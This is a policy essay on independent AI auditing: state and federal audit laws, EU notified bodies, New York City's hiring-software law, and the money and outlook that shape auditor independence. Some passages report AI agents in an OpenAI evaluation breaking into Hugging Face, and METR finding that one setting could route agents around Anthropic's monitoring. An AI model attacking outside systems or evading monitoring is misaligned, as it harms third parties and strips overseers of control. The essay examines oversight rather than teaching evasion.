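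That limits the usefulness of the law's main provision for the public, which lets anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report until ten years after the auditor's registration ends. It may investigate, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board. To report misconduct, a claimant would have to learn that an audit had taken place, who did it and what was wrong with it. The auditor's employees are more likely to know, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or retaliating against them.

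Legislators also weakened the rules on moving between auditors and the companies they audit. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they may start work there the day after their part ends. Earlier versions also barred an auditor from examining a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. That bar now applies only to individuals who, in their former job, were materially responsible for the subject of the audit or materially participated in it. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting these requirements.

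Other California bills have proposed audits that these auditors might perform. Legislators passed laws on frontier models and companion chatbots in 2025 after dropping the independent audits from both. The bill closest to the benefits case, AB 1018, would require developers of systems used for "consequential decisions" to hire independent auditors and publish a summary of the auditors' feedback. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026.

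### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Illinois requires audits only of the largest developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to examine its internal controls and its compliance with the state's AI safety act. The auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of such models and, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds, be free from financial conflicts. The act also entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

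Each developer partly sets the standard it is audited against. The act requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to decide when a model might be dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied, so a developer that set a lax threshold and kept to it might well get a clean report.

The consequences are firmer than in California. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Failing to have the audit done is a violation, and Levi and colleagues give the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

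The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from its developer's control. The benefits tool does none of these things. Even if each of the 450 honest claimants had lost $5,000, the total would be $2.25 million, less than 0.25% of the financial threshold.

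Connecticut's scheme covers a wider range of harms but relies on volunteers. Legislators passed it twice, first in SB 5, which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Section 47 of a later bill, HB 5222, replaced that version with a substantially similar one, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The operative text is therefore in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

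From October 2027 the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant proposes its own scope, including the harms it wants to prevent, an acceptable level of risk for each, and the measurements and targets it will use. One applicant could propose to verify that no more than half the people a benefits tool flags are honest, and another could propose to cover only data security. The department decides which proposals to approve, so the state can veto a scope without having to write the standards.

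An IVO must reassess a model, and if necessary suspend its verification, after a material change to the model's training data, intended use or setting. The commissioner can remove an IVO if a model it verified later causes the harm it was supposed to prevent and the failure reflects a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. None of the other US laws described here ties an auditor's standing so directly to what happens to people after an audit.

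The main reason for a company to volunteer is that it can use its verification as evidence in private lawsuits, which Fathom, a philanthropically funded non-profit that promotes IVOs and sponsored SB 813, calls a "meaningful market incentive". The Connecticut General Assembly limited this benefit to private claims for personal injury or property damage that concern a risk the verification covered. A company cannot use its verification against the Attorney General or a state agency, and loses the benefit if it misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. If a claimant sues over a stopped payment, the vendor might be unable to rely on its verification, because the claim might not be for injury or property damage.

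The University of Connecticut will help evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. The evaluation criteria may include how many companies took part, how well the pilot met its targets for preventing harm, and how it affected innovation and economic growth. The act does not list the experience of the people affected, although it does not prevent the university from asking them.

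Two other states have gone less far, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Ohio has a bill that would create a voluntary licence and, as in Connecticut, let each IVO choose the risks it assesses.

The federal proposals resemble the Illinois law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have a federal centre license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff, and the centre could refer problems to the Attorney General. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. Congress had passed neither by early December. Transformer reported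 in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a revised version of the FRONTIER bill would set no binding federal safety standards, but would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Notified bodies and platform audits in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets some outside bodies decide whether a product may go on sale, a power that no American IVO yet has. Member states designate these organisations, called notified bodies, to assess products against EU law, as they have long done for medical devices. For AI, a notified body checks whether the developer's quality management and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements. It can refuse a certificate, or later suspend or withdraw one.

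But few systems have to go through this. Among the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and only if the developer has not fully applied the recognised standards. Developers of the others assess their own systems. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the vendor of the benefits tool would probably certify its own compliance. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already applies to the product.

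The EU's Digital Services Act covers different companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, including a duty to assess and reduce the risks that its service creates for fundamental rights, elections and children. The company must cooperate and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. (Academic researchers have a separate route to platforms' data.)

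A platform audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the company has a month after receiving the recommendations to say how it will carry them out or to justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential material. The European Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law sets the audit's scope, access and consequences, but the company chooses and pays its auditor.

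### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City required audits before any of these American states did. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise to at most $1,500 for later ones.

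The auditor mostly calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment practice often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability. It does not require the auditor to check whether a high score predicts good work. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the tool.

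The definition of a covered tool is narrower still. Under the city's rules, the law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. The law therefore applies if a tool counts for 40 per cent of a hiring decision and two interviews count for 30 per cent each, but not if the tool counts for 30 per cent and one of the interviews for 40, even though a low score may still keep someone from getting the job. The employer itself judges how much weight the score carries.

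Three investigations have examined the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the other 373 broke the law, because an employer that considers itself outside the law's scope need not publish anything. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or perhaps because employers with worse figures had decided that the law did not cover them.

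Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, which examines the law from the auditors' side. They report that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people working under the law disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, but the finding about the narrowed definition fits what the students found.

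The New York State Comptroller then examined the city department responsible for enforcement, in an audit published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's information line, 75 per cent never reached the right department. Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate of non-compliance, and the potential violations may turn out to have explanations. But both reviews covered the same companies, so a lack of violations cannot explain the difference in their findings.

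The law failed on several parts of the mandate. Employers could decide whether the law applied to them, auditors had no power to compel anything, and a bad audit result had no direct consequence. Enforcement depended on complaints from job applicants, who seldom knew that a tool had scored them.

### The case for waiting

Trade associations argue that states are building audit systems too early. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accountancy firm EY, opposed SB 813 in a letter written the day after the August amendments. California has no general requirement for private companies to have AI audits and has not decided which uses of AI warrant one. The alliance's main objection is that the bill would create a class of approved auditors before legislators settle these questions. It argues that audit methods differ with the system, the setting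 and the risk, so early approval could entrench the wrong ones.

The letter also argues that the law does too little to ensure auditors' quality. An applicant needs no minimum experience, accreditation or record of similar work, and nobody has to validate its methods independently. Customers and courts may still take the state's designation as a sign of reliability. The letter also warns that audits may not stay voluntary, because if a court can consider that a company had an audit, other companies may buy one for protection. The law does not specify who identifies the standards that give an audit this legal weight, or how.

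That last gap exists partly because the amendments that the Business Software Alliance welcomed removed the commission that would have adopted the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field where companies use AI. TechNet, another trade association, warned that companies would face conflicting schemes in California, Connecticut and Ohio.

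The argument about order has some force. New York required audits before it had a workable definition of either a covered tool or a qualified auditor, and got few audits. But California could reply that it is preparing auditors before requiring audits. When TechNet and the Chamber opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for auditors' conduct. Legislators could not start with either step if they accepted the lack of qualified auditors as a reason not to require audits and the lack of required audits as a reason not to qualify auditors.

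International standards would address TechNet's worry about conflicting rules, and SB 813 already tells the agency to align with existing standards where practicable. The Business Software Alliance wants that alignment to be firm. It also wants companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, which are a company's studies of its own system's likely effects. These are cheaper than audits and probably useful, since a city agency that had done one might have counted its honest claimants without outside help, but they give no one else a way to check the count. The trouble in New York came largely from what the law left to employers' judgement, and self-assessment would leave more to them.

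### Frontier developers or everyday uses

None of the laws described above would require an outside audit of the benefits tool. Legislators who want to extend the duty to audit have to decide what to cover first, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

Brundage and colleagues would start with the companies that develop the most capable models. They argue that an auditor has to examine the whole organisation, because risk comes from the combination of a company's software, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Tests of the finished product would miss any harm a model does before its release and any theft of the model.

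In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation*, August 2026). An audit confined to deployed uses would not have covered these agents, because no customer had deployed them.

Audits that start with developers can look beyond catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues want them to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Legislators and developers have chosen a narrower scope. The Illinois act and both federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control,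 and automated research that could speed up the other three. A draft bill from his company, Anthropic, would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds like those in Illinois.

A good argument for this narrower scope is that some harms, such as an epidemic, cannot be undone, whereas a city can still repay a claimant, even if the payment is late and inadequate. The narrower scope also involves only a few companies, so a small number of auditors could cover them all.

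Kalkar and colleagues object that this confuses whom to examine with who needs the evidence. Employers, hospitals and public agencies have to decide whether and how to use a system. In one survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations learn little about a model's effect on their staff or clients from a report on whether it could help build a weapon. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside audit.

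Kalkar and colleagues also worry about how the first mandates will shape the profession. Auditors develop methods for the questions they have to answer, and train their successors to use them. If the mandates cover only catastrophic risk, the field may become very good at studying it but have few people who can examine an AI system in a benefits office. Kalkar and colleagues want audits to also cover reliability, accessibility, effects on work and services, and who receives the benefits and burdens of a system. Harms in these areas are already happening, and most will never come near a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

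Under the proposal, legislators would choose which uses to audit according to how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how sensitive the data are, how many people the system affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether those people can contest a decision. Existing rules or a developer's own tests would sometimes be enough. The benefits tool seems a strong candidate for an outside audit, since someone whose payments stop can lose her home, and the letter she receives does not mention the score.

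The cost could still be high. Under Kalkar and colleagues' rule that a finding covers one version in one setting, 300 cities using the tool would need 300 audits, and more whenever the vendor changed it. Auditing the vendor once and running smaller checks in a sample of cities would cost far less, but it could miss a city whose investigators treat every unanswered letter as fraud.

Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal belong to organisations that evaluate frontier models, so they, like Kalkar and colleagues, would gain from the work they recommend. That does not make either argument wrong. The two kinds of audit can't replace each other, because auditors examining a model's developer would not count the 450 honest claimants in one city, and an auditor in that city's benefits office could not know that someone had stolen the model.

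The disagreement is therefore about what to audit first while auditors are scarce. The danger of irreversible harm is a good reason to audit the few largest developers soon, but not to define an auditor's job around catastrophic risk. Auditors who could examine a benefits office also need years of practice, and they will not get it unless a law requires the work or a public buyer pays for it.

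## Independence from those who are audited

Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence, because whoever pays for an audit may try to influence it. An auditor can also depend on the people who select her, who might employ her next, or who set the question she has to answer. Even if she depends on none of them, she may see the system much as its builders do, because she trained and worked with them.

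### The parts of independence

An audit can be independent in one of these ways and not in another. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, but the firm pays for it. A claimants' group might choose and pay its own auditor, but if she is a retired engineer from the company that sells the benefits tool, she may still think about the tool as her old colleagues do.

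Auditors also depend on things other than money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from control of its infrastructure, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed the work but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, which requires an independent evaluator to be able to run and repeat tests without a provider's approval. The distinction still matters in practice, because a vendor can stop an audit by closing the auditor's account, even if the auditor designed the tests.

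US law has detailed rules to protect the independence of listed companies' auditors. In 2000, the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act bars audit firms from selling their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must choose the auditor and set the fee. The lead partner must hand over the client after five years, and a firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. However, the company's own directors still choose the auditor, and the company still pays the fee.

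Regulators get their budgets and their officials' terms from statute. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, which supervises banks, have 14-year terms, and the board does not rely on Congress for its annual budget. Companies can fund a regulator without much danger to its independence if the law fixes the fee. Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their clinical trials since 1992, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, but a company that dislikes a decision can't take its fee to another agency. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined. These rules offer less protection from politicians, who can change the statute or appoint friends of the industry.

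AI auditing bodies have no common rules on independence. California restricts fees that depend on the audit's result, as well as some job moves, but lets companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the largest developers to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for an auditor who will accept easier ones.

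| Part of independence | Auditors of US listed companies | Regulators | AI auditing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The client, which pays a fee set by its independent directors | Taxpayers, or companies through fees that the law requires | The audited company, donors or, in some proposals, a common fund |
| Who selects? | The client's independent directors | The law, which decides whom the regulator oversees | Usually the audited company |
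| Who employs next? | A one-year gap protects some senior posts at the client | Some officials must wait before joining a company they oversaw | The law or contract may impose a gap |
| Who sets the question? | Mostly accounting and auditing standards | The law, and the regulator when it chooses cases | A law, a standard or the contract |
| Who shares the auditor's outlook? | A new lead partner takes over every five years | Some regulators rotate inspectors | Few rules address this |

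### What an adverse report costs the auditor

Rules on disclosure and job moves do not stop an auditor from worrying about losing the client. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from the vendor of the benefits tool, which sells it to many cities. The firm finds that three in four of the people flagged are honest. If it reports this plainly, there is a 50 per cent chance that the vendor will go elsewhere and the firm will lose five more years of fees. The expected loss is:

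0.5 × 5 × $2 million = $5 million

The firm could instead mention only the tool's 95 per cent accuracy. If an overseer catches such false leniency 10 per cent of the time, the expected penalty outweighs the loss only when:

0.1 × penalty > $5 million

penalty > $50 million

A $50 million fine equals 25 years of fees from the vendor. A small audit firm could not pay it, and if a $10 million fine would already bankrupt the firm, the larger fine would add no deterrence. A smaller penalty would work if the overseer caught more false reports. If it caught half of them, a penalty above $10 million would be enough.

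If a public body assigns the auditor each year regardless of whether last year's report pleased the vendor, an adverse report no longer costs the firm future audit fees. The expected loss is then zero, so any penalty outweighs it, even if the vendor pays the whole bill. But assignment does not help if the firm also sells the vendor other services. With $4 million a year of consulting at stake on the same odds, the expected loss is $10 million.

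| Arrangement | Expected loss from an adverse report | Penalty needed if the overseer catches 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses the auditor | $5 million | More than $50 million |
| A public body assigns the auditor | None | Any penalty |
| A public body assigns the auditor, who also sells the vendor $4 million a year of consulting | $10 million | More than $100 million |

These figures are invented, and they leave out professional pride and the damage that exposure would do to the firm's reputation. But they show why a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result, such as California's, achieves little while future fees are still at stake.

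### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a version of this remedy on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, which Raji and colleagues cite in favour of central payment.

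Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the usual one. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

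Under the usual system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They recorded 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so differences in honesty or skill between auditors cannot explain the result. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

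This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it does not isolate the effect of assignment, because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together. A scheme that copied only one of these changes might achieve much less.

The results probably apply fairly well to the benefits tool. Just as an engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with another instrument, a second auditor could draw another sample of closed cases and recount the honest claimants. If 300 cities used the tool, there would also be enough audits to share among many firms. The results are harder to apply to developers of the most capable models, because only a few organisations can examine them, so a random draw might offer little choice or pick someone unqualified. There is also no agreed measurement that a second auditor could repeat for questions such as whether a model is hiding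 its aims.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the plants, so more truthful audits of the benefits tool might not by themselves reduce wrong investigations.

### When the issuer pays for the rating

The credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis is a cautionary example. Banks that turned home loans into securities paid private agencies to rate how safe those securities were. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and risky loans ended up inside securities with the highest grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

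The rating agencies had government recognition, much as a designated IVO will have in California. Recognition gave their ratings more weight without changing who chose and paid the agencies. Both payment and optimistic models of house prices contributed to the failure. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission has not created the board.

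### Other ways to pay for an audit

Under the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, AI companies would be assigned auditors. A law would require the companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator would hold the money, and neither companies nor auditors would help govern the fund. For each audit, qualified IVOs would submit a plan and a price. A committee would compare prices only after deciding which plans were technically good enough. The benefits tool's vendor could object that the assigned auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a replacement.

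The administrator would pay for each completed stage of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It would also keep a reserve for repeating audits, which would serve the same purpose as the engineers' second measurements in Gujarat. Neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto the use of that reserve.

The main American precedent for this design is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It is only a partial precedent. The law makes companies and stockbrokers pay into a common fund, but the fund pays for oversight of the audit firms, which companies still choose and pay themselves. A common fund could also make auditors complacent, because they would get work without having to satisfy a client. Kalkar and colleagues would guard against this by having the committee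 consider the quality of an IVO's past audits when choosing one.

A company can set up a trust without waiting for a law. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what people may post. Meta cannot revoke the trust, which began with $130 million for six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement, so a member can rule against Meta without risking her post. But the board could not continue if Meta stopped adding money from time to time, so the trust gives the board as a whole less protection if it makes many decisions Meta dislikes.

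Mixed funding reduces the influence of any one funder. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. An auditing body for benefits tools could similarly combine public money with vendors' fees, though a city that uses the tool also has reasons to prefer an audit that attracts little attention.

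When philanthropy funds an audit, the audited company doesn't pay for it. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, which seems reasonable for a single audit. Over a longer period, though, donors decide which questions get funded. A body that wanted to follow benefits claimants for ten years would have to keep persuading foundations that the subject still mattered.

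Some evaluators refuse companies' money. METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that refuses fees has no fees to lose, but it still needs the company's permission to do the work. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure come under pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody censors them. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could no longer see inside the company, even though it would still have its donations.

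### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to admit "embedded" evaluators, who have roughly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring entirely. It also reported a bug that left some activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

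In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, four more than planned. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The companies then promised more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same commitment, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*

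By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains this arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable when the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

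SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The last objection also undermines the comparison with banking, since a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The charge of closeness is harder to assess. After the March trial, METR published serious faults in Anthropic's monitoring, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to leave out. But the trial was short, so it does not show whether evaluators would stay independent after sharing an office with the company's staff for years.

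Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access because AI companies change their systems too quickly for occasional visits, but they acknowledge that long proximity can weaken evaluators' independence. Evaluators could rotate between reviews, wait before taking a job with the developer or its competitors, and disclose personal as well as financial ties. But a new evaluator has to learn the company's systems again, and a waiting period makes recruitment harder in a field with few experts. Where rotation isn't possible, colleagues from outside the office could review the embedded team's findings. Ayres and Braithwaite considered the same trade-off for government inspectors.

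### Disputes over publication

Coverage of the October arrangement differed on how free METR was to publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These accounts are compatible. Under terms that Charnock and colleagues attribute to Amodei, a company may remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

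A finding can be both unfavourable and sensitive. Publishing a flaw that lets agents escape monitoring would embarrass the company and might also help an attacker. Someone has to decide whether a redaction protects security or the company's reputation, and the company has an interest in the answer. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. OpenAI had wider powers in the summer investigation, when it could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Kalkar and colleagues regard tensions over publication as an early sign that embedded evaluation could lose its independence.

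### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and stresses that it remains responsible for the safety of its own models.

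The two companies already had close commercial ties. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. She writes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that it would pay directly because neither existed yet.

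That is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a business partner. Accenture has a user's interest in Claude and a contract with Anthropic, so it would probably count as a second party under both ISO/IEC's classification and that of Costanza-Chock and colleagues. As a large user, it has some reason to want Claude's faults found. But a damaging report could also hurt the business it is building around Claude, and a common fund would not remove its incentive to avoid one.

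Charnock and colleagues' minimum standard requires evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. The Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with that standard. Financial-audit rules also treat some business relationships with a client as incompatible with independence, even when the auditor's work is good. Accenture may produce useful tests, but outsiders should consider its other interests when judging any favourable conclusion it reaches.

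### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House released the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord also calls for them to monitor risks and establish internal controls, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings and the company's response. It may bring outside assessment to companies that would not have started it on their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to those Amodei had proposed.

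The accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it leaves open who is qualified and how evaluators should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that designed the controls under review. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open.

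Kalkar and colleagues fear that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification before a proper system exists. Charnock and colleagues would rather start now and strengthen the arrangements later, though they identify a risk that companies may commission optional reviews more readily when they expect favorable results. Evaluators can still learn what access they need from a voluntary start, as they did in the March trial. It becomes a problem if legislators treat the early arrangements as the finished system.

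Evaluators also lack the power to act on what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They add that banking supervision also began by agreement among banks and became binding by statute only later. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. A law could stop companies from withdrawing access when they dislike a report, but it would do less for independence if each company could still choose its evaluator.

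### The outlook auditors share

Even a well-paid auditor whom the company did not choose may look for the same things as the company's own staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessments could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the center trace part of the danger to professional culture, because many evaluators and AI company employees move in the same social and professional circles and share "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks. This could create a "monoculture" in which both groups overlook the same problems.

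In a disclosure that SE Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify some METR employees from work on Anthropic. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated someone she was auditing.

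The rules on how auditors are paid and selected would not correct a shared outlook, because a common fund would still have to assign auditors from the same small pool. Three machine-learning specialists auditing the benefits tool might never think to ask why some claimants had stopped answering letters, even with no pressure to leave the question out.

Shared training has advantages too. METR said that some of the faults it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past connections to AI companies would be impractical and undesirable, since so few people have the expertise. A shared outlook does not always make auditors lenient. Evaluators who left a company because they feared a catastrophe may judge it more harshly than outsiders would, at least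 on that subject. But they are more likely to miss harms that neither they nor their former colleagues study.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose mixed teams that include experts in the field where a system is used and, where necessary, people who know the affected community. They cite a proposal for accessibility testing in which people with disabilities help look for a system's faults, and evaluators test the system in homes and workplaces as well as the laboratory. They also suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work to measure how well they normally perform. This could reveal that a team regularly misses a known kind of harm, but only if whoever designs the test has thought of that harm.

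Adding people with a different outlook to an audit may change little if they have no authority over it. In 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan institute ran any of the models. Similarly, an audit team for the benefits tool could ask a welfare adviser to write realistic test claims but still not count the claimants who gave up.

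## Access to evidence and publication of findings

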